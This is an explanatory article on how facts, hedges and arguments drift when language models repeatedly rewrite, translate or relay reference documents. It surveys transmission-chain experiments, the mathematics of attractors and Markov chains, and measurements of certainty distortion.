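# Cumulative distortion when language models repeatedly revise shared reference documents

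## What is cumulative distortion, and how does it differ from an ordinary mistake?

Cumulative distortion is the gradual change of a text's facts or meaning over many revisions, when each editor works from the latest version rather than from the evidence behind it. It matters most in reference documents, such as wiki pages, manuals and specifications, which many people or programs consult as a record of fact or agreement. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of the revision, and they can rewrite a page many times in the period when a human editor might have revised it once.

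An invented example shows how the damage builds up. The example is a sentence from the specification of a backup service, software that copies a company's data and restores it after a failure.

| Version | Text | The editor's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the vendor's March test, restores usually finished within 30 minutes; those above 10 GB sometimes failed. | |
| 1 | In the vendor's March test, restores usually finished within 30 minutes. | Another page already lists known failures. |
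| 2 | Restores usually finish within 30 minutes. | A specification describes the product, not its testing. |
| 3 | Restores finish within 30 minutes. | House style forbids vague words such as "usually". |
| 4 | Every restore finishes within 30 minutes. | A requirement should state its scope. |

Version 4 is false because some large restores in the vendor's test never finished. Yet an editor comparing it with version 3 would find little to object to, because in a specification, "restores finish within 30 minutes" already means all restores. No single edit is clearly to blame, since one could argue that version 3 was also false, or that the trouble began when version 1 dropped the warning.

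Cumulative distortion, or drift, is unintended change in a document's facts or meaning that builds up over successive revisions. An ordinary mistake can be traced to a single edit. If someone types 300 for 30, a comparison with the previous version shows the error, and undoing that edit repairs it. A mistake can become part of drift if it survives. Suppose nobody notices the 300, and the next editor changes a table of time limits to match it. Two passages now support the wrong figure, and undoing the original edit leaves the page contradicting itself.

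### The forms drift takes

Each version in the example shows a different form of distortion. Version 1 deletes information. Version 2 drops the attribution, so a reader can no longer tell who measured the time or when. Version 3 drops a qualification, and version 4 changes a fact.

Readers can spot deletions more easily than altered facts because deletions make a document shorter. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models edit real documents and counted elements, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after. They attributed a lower count to deletion and the remaining damage to corruption of content that was still there. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it. A shorter document is therefore a less useful warning sign with stronger models, since changing 200 grams of butter to 800 doesn't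 affect a recipe's length.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) calls it certainty distortion when a rewrite meant to preserve meaning changes how confident a claim sounds. Losing a qualification such as "may" or "usually" is one example, but a rewrite can also make a claim sound less confident.

Changed emphasis is harder to pin down, because much of the original material can remain. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a chain of three human retellings. The original is about a lonely older man who likes to talk politics with neighbours who would rather not, while his wife is away looking after a grandchild. By the third retelling, the wife is the main character, and she prefers the grandchild's company because she and her husband fight over politics. The husband, the grandchild and the politics remain.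 The quarrel is invented, but it grew out of a shift of attention that began two versions earlier.

### Updates, stale pages and model collapse

If the vendor repeats its test in September and finds that restores now take 20 minutes, an editor who changes the figure is making a legitimate update, because the change in meaning is deliberate and based on evidence. If the vendor instead ships a slower release and nobody updates the page, the page is now wrong because it is stale. In drift, the text changes even though the evidence has not.

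Drift and staleness need different remedies. A source check, which compares a revised claim with its evidence and not just with the previous version, will expose drift but not staleness. The March test report still supports the March figure, so somebody has to run the test again. Drift can also hide staleness, because a stale page that a model has rewritten in brisk present-tense prose looks as if someone had recently checked it.

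Model collapse, which is easy to confuse with drift, can occur when developers train each new model on the output of the previous one. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, including a catastrophic rise in error, vanishing variety and the disappearance of rare cases. All eight describe what happens to a series of models, whereas drift can occur with a single model that stays unchanged while the document changes.

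The two do share a structure, as an example from Schaeffer and colleagues shows. They fit a bell curve to some real data points, draw the same number of new points from the fitted curve, fit a second curve to those points alone, and repeat. Each fit adds a little sampling error, which later steps can't correct because they have no access to the original data. The expected squared distance between the curve's centre and the true centre grows without limit, while the curve's spread shrinks towards zero.

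*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and add the generated data to it. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise many prominent studies as unrealistic for assuming that developers throw away all earlier data at each step. For documents, however, that assumption is close to ordinary practice, because an editor who opens only the current page has in effect thrown away every earlier version.

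Text can also move from one process into the other. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the closed technical loop of training from an open social loop, in which machine-made text persists only if people or institutions select it. That text may become training data, but the social loop can have consequences without any retraining.

### Why a shared document matters more than a draft

Readers of a reference document have only the page, whereas a writer whose private draft drifts will often remember what she meant. One reader copies the 30-minute figure into a contract, another cites it in a support article, and a third gives the page to a different model as background for its answers. Correcting the specification afterwards does not correct any of these. The copies can even make the error look confirmed, since an editor who checks the specification against the support article will find that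 they agree, but only because the article took its figure from the specification.

Readers may not notice the distortion. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people judged text rewritten 100 times by a model to be more polished and more credible than the original, although it conveyed the facts less well.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose each revision keeps the same fraction r of a document's content and nothing lost ever returns. After n revisions, the document retains rⁿ of its original content. If each revision keeps 99%, about 82% remains after 20 revisions and half remains after 69. If each keeps 95%, only 36% remains after 20 revisions, compared with 98% if each keeps 99.9%. Differences in r that a reviewer would struggle to see in a single edit therefore have a large effect over many revisions.

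The formula is only a rough guide. The fraction need not stay constant. For example, a model that tends to remove hedges will eventually run out of them, and the losses may then level off. The value of r also does not include anything the model invents. Finally, the formula gives all content the same weight, even though losing one "not" can reverse the meaning of a specification.

The same average can also come from a very different process. If 29 revisions in 30 are perfect and the other destroys 30% of the document's remaining content, the average loss is still 1% per revision. After 20 revisions, documents retain 82% of their content on average, but no individual document retains that amount. About 51% of documents are undamaged, 35% have had one failure and keep 70% of their content, and 14% have had two or more and keep less than half.

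If every revision loses 1%, a reviewer who inspects a single revision will notice almost nothing, and can see the loss only by comparing many versions. If failures are rare and large, a reviewer can see the damage by looking at the right revision, but has to still be paying attention after a long run of clean ones. The second pattern seems closer to how current models behave, since Laban and colleagues trace about 80% of the degradation in their long editing tests to a few large drops.

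### What human retelling shows

Psychologists studied chains of human retellers long before language models existed. Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, began his experiments on perception and memory in 1913 and collected them in his book *Remembering* (1932). *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes in detail one of his methods, serial reproduction. A participant read a text and, after 15 to 30 minutes, wrote it out from memory. The next participant read only that version and did the same. An experiment like this, in which each participant or model receives only the previous one's output and passes on its own version, is called a transmission chain.

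Bartlett's best-known text was a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts". Near its end, a wounded man falls down at sunrise, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. In one chain of nine reproductions, the "something" becomes a black thing, then a great black thing that flies out. The fourth participant writes that "his soul fled black from his mouth" and moves the event from sunrise to sunset. In the fifth version the blackness is gone, in the sixth the soul has become a spirit, and in the ninth only the death is left. Most of these changes are sensible readings of the previous version, much like the edits to the backup specification.

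Wagoner reports that across many chains, names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few reproductions, arguments shrank to bare statements of conventional opinion, and some conclusions turned into their opposites. Bartlett also observed that one omission could account for a series of connected changes in later versions. This is the mechanism to watch for in edited documents. Once the clause about failed restores was gone, nothing left in the text contradicted "every".

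Later work with word lists measured part of this effect. In *Bartlett revisited* (2014), recall of the original words stayed constant when one person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. Participants also "remembered" related words that had never been on the list, at a steady rate in both conditions. As correct words were lost in the chains, false words therefore made up a growing share of what remained. Deleting accurate content from a text can likewise make the remainder less reliable, even if no new errors are added.

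It is uncertain how much of this applies to document editing. Bartlett used hardly any statistics, his participants wrote from memory, and his most famous story was deliberately foreign to them. A model revising a page can see the whole page, so ordinary forgetting cannot be the cause. In both cases, though, each version is based on the last, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that models in such chains also distort information.

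Bartlett's own book offers a case closer to reference documents. *Misremembering Bartlett*, by Ost and Costall, reports that textbooks commonly credit him with having shown that memory is inherently unreliable. The body of *Remembering* gives a more qualified account. It includes a Swazi herdsman who could recall the exact details of cattle sales, and a woman who still remembered two proper names from the ghost story after about ten years. Bartlett left such cases out of his summaries, and in one he called remembering "hardly ever really exact". Later writers relied mainly on the summaries, and the simplified account has hardly changed since. Other scholars dispute which of the two accounts was Bartlett's official theory, but the passages Ost and Costall quote show clearly enough that the qualifications were lost. Professionals writing about their own field introduced this distortion without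 language models.

They could also open the original, which Bartlett's participants could not. A wiki differs from a pure retelling chain in the same way, because the tenth editor of a typical page can open the second version, compare it with the current text, and restore a missing sentence or follow a footnote to the evidence. Lost content can return if someone checks the earlier versions or sources, so rⁿ does not have to hold. A model that receives only the current text and an instruction to improve it is still working in a transmission chain, even if the page's full history exists. Lost attribution does particular harm here because it removes the pointer an editor would follow to check the source. From version 2 of the backup specification onwards, an editor would first have to find out that there had been a test.

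## What happens to facts when models retell a text many times, and does the loss stop?

In a transmission chain, researchers give a language model a text and an instruction such as "rephrase this", then give the output to a fresh session with the same instruction. After 50 or 100 rounds, they compare the result with the original. The underlying evidence doesn't change, so every lost or altered fact comes from the rewriting.

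One chain of retellings proves little because models pick words partly at random, so researchers run many separate chains. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Near zero, a model almost always picks the most likely next word, while at 1 it picks less likely words more often. Versions within a chain are not independent observations, since each contains errors carried over from the one before. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which reran an earlier telephone-game experiment with 20 texts and 15 rounds, therefore used a statistical model that gives each chain its own baseline.

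Results also depend on what the researchers count. They can measure the share of statements in the latest version that the original supports, or the share of facts in the original that the latest version still contains. If a page of twenty facts shrinks to one sentence that correctly states one of them, the first measure gives 100% and the second gives 5%. Experiments can therefore seem to disagree only because they measure different kinds of damage.

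### Translating a text back and forth

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, each round translated an English text into another language and back. The main experiment used six intermediate languages and 450 texts of 100 to 200 words, drawn equally from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each did 100 rounds, with an instruction to preserve all the original meaning. These models have about eight and seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and are far weaker than the models people now use for serious editing. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split the results into single statements and checked each against the original. The score measures how much of the remaining text is true to the original, so cleanly deleting a fact doesn't lower it.

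Texts that went through French, German or Dutch lost the least, and those that went through Thai lost the most, which the researchers suspect is because the models had seen too little Thai in training. On the news articles, Llama's score fell by an average of 0.004 per round through French and 0.018 through Thai, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral's fell by 0.007 and 0.038. These averages are enough to rank the languages, but the loss could not have continued at a steady rate, since a score that starts at 1 cannot fall by 0.038 a hundred times. The averages presumably give extra weight to the early rounds, when most of the loss happened.

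One news item that Llama took through Thai shows what the loss looks like.

| Round | Vehicle | What happens | What the 50,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry | Its load of slabs falls off and wrecks a passing car; the driver gets a fine | The car's value, in pounds |
| 2 | A lorry | A stone slab falls off and damages a passing car; the driver gets a fine | The most the car could be worth, in pounds |
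| 10 | A bus | A large rock comes off it and forces cars off the road | The bus's fine, in dollars |
| 50 | A bus | A large rock strikes it and causes an explosion | Compensation for the bus, in dollars |
| 100 | A small car | A large rock hits it and causes an explosion | Compensation for the car, in dollars |

After 100 rounds, the vehicle that caused the accident has become its victim. The figure of 50,000 is still there, but it is in a different currency and measures something else. A reviewer who searched the final version only for the original numbers would find it and could miss the change. Similarly, revision might turn a specification's 30-minute time limit into a typical time of 30 minutes.

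Mixing models did not reliably help. The French chain that used both Llama and Mistral did slightly worse than either model alone, while the Thai chain fell between the two. Chains that passed through several languages in each round did worst. Only 5% to 8% of their statements were still true after 10 rounds, and about 4% after 100, so the loss levelled off only because almost nothing accurate was left.

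Smaller tests of possible remedies used 30 news articles each. With Llama and French, accuracy at a temperature near zero fell slightly over the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it was still falling at the end. Stricter instructions also preserved more facts; the strictest was not to add, omit or modify any detail. The low-temperature result in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* supports only the claim that some early loss is hard to avoid, though the paper calls degradation inevitable.

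In another of these tests, models were asked to rephrase the text without translating it and to keep its full meaning, which is closer to what an editor asks for when tidying a page. The wording quickly moved away from the original. Factual accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Here, too, a mixture of models did worse than any one of them alone.

### Passing on "the important parts"

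*Lost Before Translation* used a newer and stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, at a temperature of 1, and ran 100 chains of 100 relays for each text. The prompt told the model to share "the important parts" of the text with the next AI agent. This invites a summary, so a model that drops a detail is arguably following the prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which details a model omits as unimportant than of how faithfully it can copy.

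The first of its five studies used an invented 195-word news item about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three public libraries. The researchers marked 26 facts in it, including names, dates, figures, quotations and hedges. After 100 relays, an average of 8.8 facts remained in a text of about 50 words. The final text was denser than the original, as a competent summary would be, with one tracked fact for roughly every six words instead of every seven and a half.

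The chains lost about two thirds of their facts within 20 relays, and then the number settled at around nine. If the loss had continued at the same rate, only a 243rd of the facts would have been left after 100 relays, or about a tenth of one fact. The compounding formula rⁿ, which assumes that each revision keeps the same fraction, therefore greatly overestimates the loss here. The number probably settled because once a message contains only its important parts, the instruction no longer gives the model anything to remove.

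Some kinds of fact lasted much longer than others. The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities usually did too. The city council survived in about half the chains. It took 7 to 57 relays for half of the dates, people's names and vote counts to disappear, but only one to three for half of the percentages, quotations, claims, durations and hedges. Hedges often disappeared while the statements they qualified stayed, a form of certainty distortion.

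However, this ranking is based on one article, and some of its categories contain only one fact. The only place name is also the subject of the opening sentence, so it may have survived because models preserve place names well or because they keep whatever comes first. An experiment that moved the same facts around within the article could distinguish between these explanations.

At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to present the text to a human reader. This recovered no lost facts, and the average stayed at about nine. A model asked to expand a thin page can add words, but it can't restore details missing from the page, such as the 35 new jobs mentioned in the original.

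### Tone, viewpoints and arguments

The other four studies looked at features that a list of facts would not capture. In the second study, ten short texts about artificial sweeteners made the same points with very different degrees of confidence. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, they began between 2.4 and 7.2, but after 100 relays all ten averaged close to 4.4.

The third study used a text that set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived. The proportion of texts that acknowledged any trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. Language about frameworks and pillars replaced phrases like "one perspective emphasizes", which made a disagreement between people read like a neutral analysis. But the study counted a view as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so it could have counted a good paraphrase as a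 loss.

In the fourth study, each text gave four arguments about a policy, two that people tend to find persuasive and two that they don't. The final texts contained 25% of the key phrases from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weak ones. Most of that gap appeared only when the arguments shared a text. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its key phrases when it was retold alone and 14% when it was retold with the other three arguments. Arguments for and against the policies survived about equally well, so the retellings did not seem biased toward either side. A minor caveat in a reference document may therefore be more likely to be lost on a crowded page than on a page of its own, though this is an inference from two texts about politics.

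The fifth study followed the emotions in social media posts about a change of job. Anger, anxiety and joy mostly survived, but only 4% of the posts that began with disgust still expressed it at the end. After 100 relays, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious. When the model was then asked to rewrite them for a human reader, only 27% did, and most of the rest had become hopeful. One new instruction can evidently change a text more than 100 repetitions of the old one. Teams that turn engineering notes into customer help pages routinely change the instruction in this way.

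For each study, the researchers then gave about 200 people either the originals or the final versions. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. Almost nobody in the second group could say how many jobs the project would create (2%) or which councilman had opposed it (1%), but 88% knew what share of residents supported it. That last result is consistent with the poor survival of percentages if the headline figure of 62% usually lasted while the other three percentages disappeared.

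Readers noticed some of the loss. They rated the shortened article as less informative and the final versions of the multi-sided texts as much less balanced. On the campus-speaker text, the average rating for presenting both sides fairly fell from 6.5 to 4.5 out of 7. Readers also found the emotional posts less genuine. Only the sweetener texts gained credibility after the retellings. People may therefore notice when a text loses information or balance but miss a change in how confident it sounds.

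### The mathematics of an attractor

An attractor is a kind of text that different starting texts move towards when they are rewritten repeatedly. The sweetener experiment can reveal one because texts that started far apart ended up close together. The library article's chains all began with the same text, so they can't show whether different texts would converge.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) took 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, and ran each through five chains of 50 rounds with each of six models. In some chains the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, in others it had to write something new inspired by the text, and in the rest it had to continue the text. After each round, software measured the text's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity,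 reading difficulty and length.

For each property, they plotted its value in the final text against its value in the original and fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is where the line meets the vertical axis and s is its slope. If s is zero, the starting value does not affect the result. If s is 1 and I is zero, the chain leaves the property unchanged on average.

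Now suppose that another 50 rounds would act on the text in the same way. A value x* that those rounds leave unchanged must satisfy x* = I + s × x*. Rearranging gives

x* = I / (1 − s)

which is the fixed point, or the position of the attractor. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that each block of 50 rounds multiplies the distance from x* by s. After k blocks the distance is sᵏ times what it was at the start, so it shrinks towards zero whenever s lies between −1 and 1.

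As an invented example, if the property is length in characters, with I = 600 and s = 0.4, the fixed point is 600 / (1 − 0.4) = 1,000 characters.

| Text | Start | After 50 rounds | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,320 | 1,128 |
| Short | 500 | 800 | 920 | 968 |

The long text shrinks, and the short one grows by 500 characters. The equation does not predict whether the added text will be true.

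Perez and colleagues define the strength of an attractor as 1 − s. In the example this is 0.6, meaning that 50 rounds close 60% of the gap. They describe strength as running from 0 to 1, which works only for slopes between 0 and 1. A slope of −0.5 would also lead to a fixed point, with the text landing on alternate sides of it from one block to the next, but its strength would be 1.5. For the sweetener texts, the spread in confidence shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.12 and a strength of nearly 0.9, though over 100 relays instead of 50.

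Every combination of model, task and property in the experiment had a slope that implies a fixed point. The fixed point is an extrapolation, though, and a text may still be far from it after 50 rounds. To check their method, Perez and colleagues fitted lines to the first 10 rounds, compared the predictions with round 50, and judged by eye that the two agreed. But the method can't find more than one attractor, because a straight line other than the diagonal can cross it only once. The positivity scores for the two Llama models gathered in two clusters, so a single fixed point could lie between them, at a value that few texts reach.

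The more useful finding for editors is that attraction depended on the task. It was strongest in chains that continued a text and weakest in chains that rephrased it. In another test, the instructions to one model ranged from "very minor" to "radical" changes, and for every property except length, attraction grew as the instructions allowed more freedom. A model's own tendencies seem to shape the text more when it has more freedom to change it. Those tendencies also differ between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, whereas GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer, so retelling does not always shorten a text as it did in the library experiment.

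A single rewrite was often a poor guide to the final text in a chain. When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic writing than Llama3-8B in the first round, but after nine rounds Llama3-8B's writing was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. Someone who compared single edits to choose a model for maintaining a wiki could therefore pick the wrong one.

One of the published examples also shows facts changing, although none of these four properties is accuracy. In the original, an angry Vietnam veteran tells a critic, "You are certainly no friend of mine", and quotes the insults as proof. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased this 50 times, with instructions to keep the meaning, the veteran was announcing the end of a friendship and the quoted insults were gone. In the chain where the task was to continue the text, the 50th version was a tribute to a dear friend who had died.

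### Texts that settle and texts that wander

More recent experiments have measured changes in wording. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times in succession. They measured how much each revision changed the text by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, then dividing by the length of the longer version.

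At a temperature of zero, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth only 0.03%. The model eventually returned every abstract unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default temperature this took longer, but 94% of the abstracts still reached that point within ten revisions. Fifteen abstracts written in 2020, before language models were in common use, behaved similarly.

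For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the size of the changes:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

Here Δₜ is the fraction of the text that changes between version t and version t + 1. Since e^(−0.923) is about 0.4, apart from a constant 0.7%, each revision changes about 40% as much text as the one before. The curve gives changes of about 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% for the first four revisions.

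The constant change of 0.7% per revision is easy to overlook. It is harmless if the model keeps switching one comma on and off, but if the model changes a different phrase each time, the text can drift far from the original over 100 revisions. Comparing only neighbouring versions can't distinguish these cases. A model may also change a text that it previously returned unchanged. At the default temperature, almost all the abstracts came back unchanged at some point, but 44% of them changed again in the tenth revision.

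*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) treats each possible sentence as a state and each rewrite as a jump between states. The chance of each jump depends only on the current sentence, the model, its settings and the prompt, which makes the process a Markov chain. The chain can settle into a small set of sentences that it never leaves, such as a single sentence or a loop of two, or it can keep producing new ones.

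Both happened when models rephrased the opening sentences of news articles, book summaries and film scripts. If a model always chose the most likely word, it soon began to repeat itself. One small model alternated indefinitely between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Another settled into alternating between a story that commences with a prologue and a narrative that begins with one. This second model dropped the original's "we" in the first round and never returned to the original sentence.

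When models chose words with some randomness, the text kept changing for much longer. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences 500 times each. In the last 50 rounds, 66% to 76% of these chains of rephrasings still produced at least one new sentence, depending on the type of text. Whole paragraphs hardly ever repeated exactly over 50 rounds, although individual sentences within them often did. Alternating between two prompts or two models increased the variety further.

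These results are compatible with those for the abstracts. In the 500-round experiment, the model was told to rephrase, so it had to look for new words. For the abstracts, it was told to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrase. Whether a text stops changing depends at least partly on whether the instructions allow the model to leave it unchanged.

### Why a stable text need not be accurate

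A text stops changing once it fits the model's preferences, which is little evidence that it still agrees with its source. In the backup specification, the false sentence "Every restore finishes within 30 minutes" is short and clear, with no vague words to remove, so it would probably survive many further requests to improve its style.

The usual measures of change can also miss a serious error. Wu and colleagues treat a text as settled when two successive revisions each alter less than 2% of it and change its word count by less than 3%. Deleting the "not" from "must not" removes four characters, counting the space, which is only 0.4% of a 1,000-character abstract. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping the revisions once the changes become this small, which is a sensible way to avoid wasted work but doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate.

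In a separate check of meaning, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts. It preferred the tenth revision every time and gave all three versions full marks for technical fidelity. GPT-5.5 may well have preserved everything, but perfect scores from one model can't show whether it would have noticed a small error, and ten abstracts are too few to rule out rare errors.

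The Markov chain also explains why waiting longer does not bring lost facts back. Imagine two specifications, one of which says that restores usually finish within 30 minutes and the other that they always do. If a rewrite turns both into "Restores finish within 30 minutes", nobody who sees only that sentence can tell which specification it came from. Geng and colleagues state the general rule in terms of relative entropy, a measure of how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. If X and Y describe the texts that two different originals might have become, and P is one more round of rewriting, then

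D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

Another retelling can leave two different originals as easy to tell apart as before or make them harder to tell apart, but never easier. When both converge on the same stable text, information about at least one of them is lost, and recovering it requires a source outside the chain.

A document may remain useful for some purposes while losing the details it needs for others. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had models of seven to eight billion parameters rephrase hospital notes. In one experiment, a model rephrased its own output five times. After each round, the researchers trained prediction software on some of the new notes and tested it on others from the same round. The software remained about as good at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, but it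 became progressively worse at assigning the right diagnostic codes from about 8,000 possibilities.

Predicting whether a patient will return to hospital requires a general picture of how ill they are, which many details in a note support, but a rare diagnosis may depend on one phrase. Similarly, readers can still find answers to common questions in a manual that has lost an exception that matters to one customer in a thousand, so a reviewer who tests it only with common questions will conclude that nothing is wrong.

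The study's checks on single rewrites suggest how this happens. When Llama rephrased a note once, the original supported 90% of the statements in the new version, but the new version contained only 59% of the facts in the original. For notes of more than 2,000 words, the share of facts retained fell to 31%, while the share of supported statements hardly changed. Rephrasing in pieces of about 150 words raised the share of facts retained to 79%, but it also introduced more errors because the model no longer had the context that explained a passage. Liu and colleagues based these percentages on a small sample of notes, with Gemini 2.5 as the judge. Compounding them over five rounds would be a mistake, since the chains above show that the rate of loss can change considerably after the first few rounds.

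### How closely does retelling resemble editing?

In most chains, the model is asked for a complete new version of the text. An editor who wants a date corrected has no reason to request one, and even a full rewrite can copy most of the page word for word. The experiment with conference abstracts is the closest to this kind of light editing, because the model was instructed to leave good sentences alone. GPT-5.5 largely did so, changing about 6% of the text in the first round. The losses in the library article and the Thai translations are much larger, but those tasks were summarizing and translating, so the results are not a sound basis for predicting how fast a wiki page will deteriorate.

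The chains are also too mild a test, because they repeat one instruction, whereas a real page receives a series of different requests. One editor wants it shorter, the next wants it to suit beginners, and a third wants a new section. There is no reason to expect a text that has settled under one of these instructions to stay settled under the next. The anxious posts, for example, survived 100 relays and then changed when the audience changed. This may be one reason why Laban and colleagues saw no plateau in 100 steps of varied editing.

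The main translation and library experiments also used short texts of fewer than 200 words, and the Markov chains mostly used single sentences. Real manuals are many pages long, and the losses from long clinical notes suggest that length makes faithful rewriting harder, at least for small models.

Better models should reduce some of this damage. The worst translation results come from models from 2023 and 2024 with limited Thai, and there is no reason to expect a current leading model to turn a lorry into a bus. The abstracts show that a more recent model can revise a short text repeatedly with few changes. There is less evidence on whether information survives a long chain with newer models, but one experiment addresses this directly.

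*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested six models, including the recent gpt-6.1-sol, on 56 small computer worlds with hidden rules. A model played one short game in a world and then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for its successor. The successor received only that note, played its own game and wrote the next note, and so on for eight generations. For comparison, a single model played eight games and kept its whole history. All six models learned less in the chain, where between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from having its full history was lost.

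The length limit explains only part of this, because the designers had stated each world's rules in 300 characters. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Liu tested this by letting each writer read the full record of all earlier games, while the next player still received only the short note. In the worlds with the greatest loss, this recovered 70% to 82% of it, although only the two stronger of the three models tested this way regained most of what they had lost. With gpt-6.1-sol, the notes now contained 47% of each world's rules on average, up from 24%.

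These players had to discover the rules, and a rule might take several games to work out, so the percentages do not apply to a page whose facts are already written down. Stronger models handled the worlds where weaker ones had failed, but they still lost information in harder worlds. Liu also tried telling the writers to record their evidence, to revise the note they had inherited, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but none of these instructions did much to make up for not having the original record.

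## Do rewrites change how certain a claim sounds, or what a text argues?

Checking that every name and number in a document has survived can miss a change that matters more to the reader than a lost date. *From 'May' to 'Is'* gives an example from a chest X-ray report that was paraphrased repeatedly. The radiologist wrote that there "could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning small amounts of fluid around the lungs. In a later version the effusions "may be present", and later still they "are present". The nouns haven't changed, but a possibility that gave a doctor reason to look again has become a finding. An editor comparing neighbouring versions would probably accept the change from "could" to "may", since the two words mean nearly the same thing.

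### How to measure a change in confidence

Suppose c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original x₀ and a rewrite x₁, the change is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It is the sum of the share that gained certainty and the share that lost it. The rate doesn't show how large the changes are. It also doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so even a justified increase in certainty counts as distortion.

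Measuring c is difficult. Older software scored one sentence at a time, and its scores bunched together near the top of the scale. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence whose findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore estimated δ directly. They showed a model, gpt-5.4-mini, both texts without saying which was the original, and it rated which one sounded more confident on a five-point scale. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted a tie if the two answers favored different texts.

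They then compared the model's judgments with those of 129 people. The people often disagreed: their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model's judgments had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human opinion, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The model is therefore a fair stand-in for a reader, though readers are unsure about small differences.

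In another check, the researchers gave an early version of the judge 100 pairs of sentences meant to express equal certainty. It reported a shift in 13 pairs, nine of them towards greater certainty. Some of the pairs may really have differed, but a distortion rate not much above 10% could be mostly noise.

### What a single rewrite does

The main experiment used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for other readers, either as a New York Times journalist would report it or in plain language for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the original.

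| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these shifts were slight. The rates for news fall to between 4.3% and 15.6% when limited to pairs that the judge called clearly different. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano and Llama on the science sentences, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often, and Llama on the X-ray sentences, which lowered it more often.

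Shortening the text, which can remove hedges, explains only part of the effect. Among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, about half of the outputs from several models still gained certainty, presumably because stronger verbs such as "discovered" replaced weaker ones. News conventions may also play a part, but the same judge found a shift in only 23.9% of news versions written by people. That comparison isn't controlled, since the human writers may have had different information and aims.

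The science sentences changed more than the X-ray ones. The researchers suggest that models saw many general scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar phrasing, whereas they know nothing about a particular patient. The difference may also come from the prompts, because only the science prompts barred the model from copying phrases from the original, such as "may be associated with". Few wiki editors would forbid a model to copy the page it is editing, so the science rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary maintenance.

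Tests on whole documents gave lower figures. When models paraphrased or summarised academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. For full sets of X-ray findings, the rate was only 2% to 5%, even though the paraphrasing prompt forbade copying. The ban on copying therefore can't fully explain the high rates for science texts. The researchers hadn't checked the document-level judge against human judgments.

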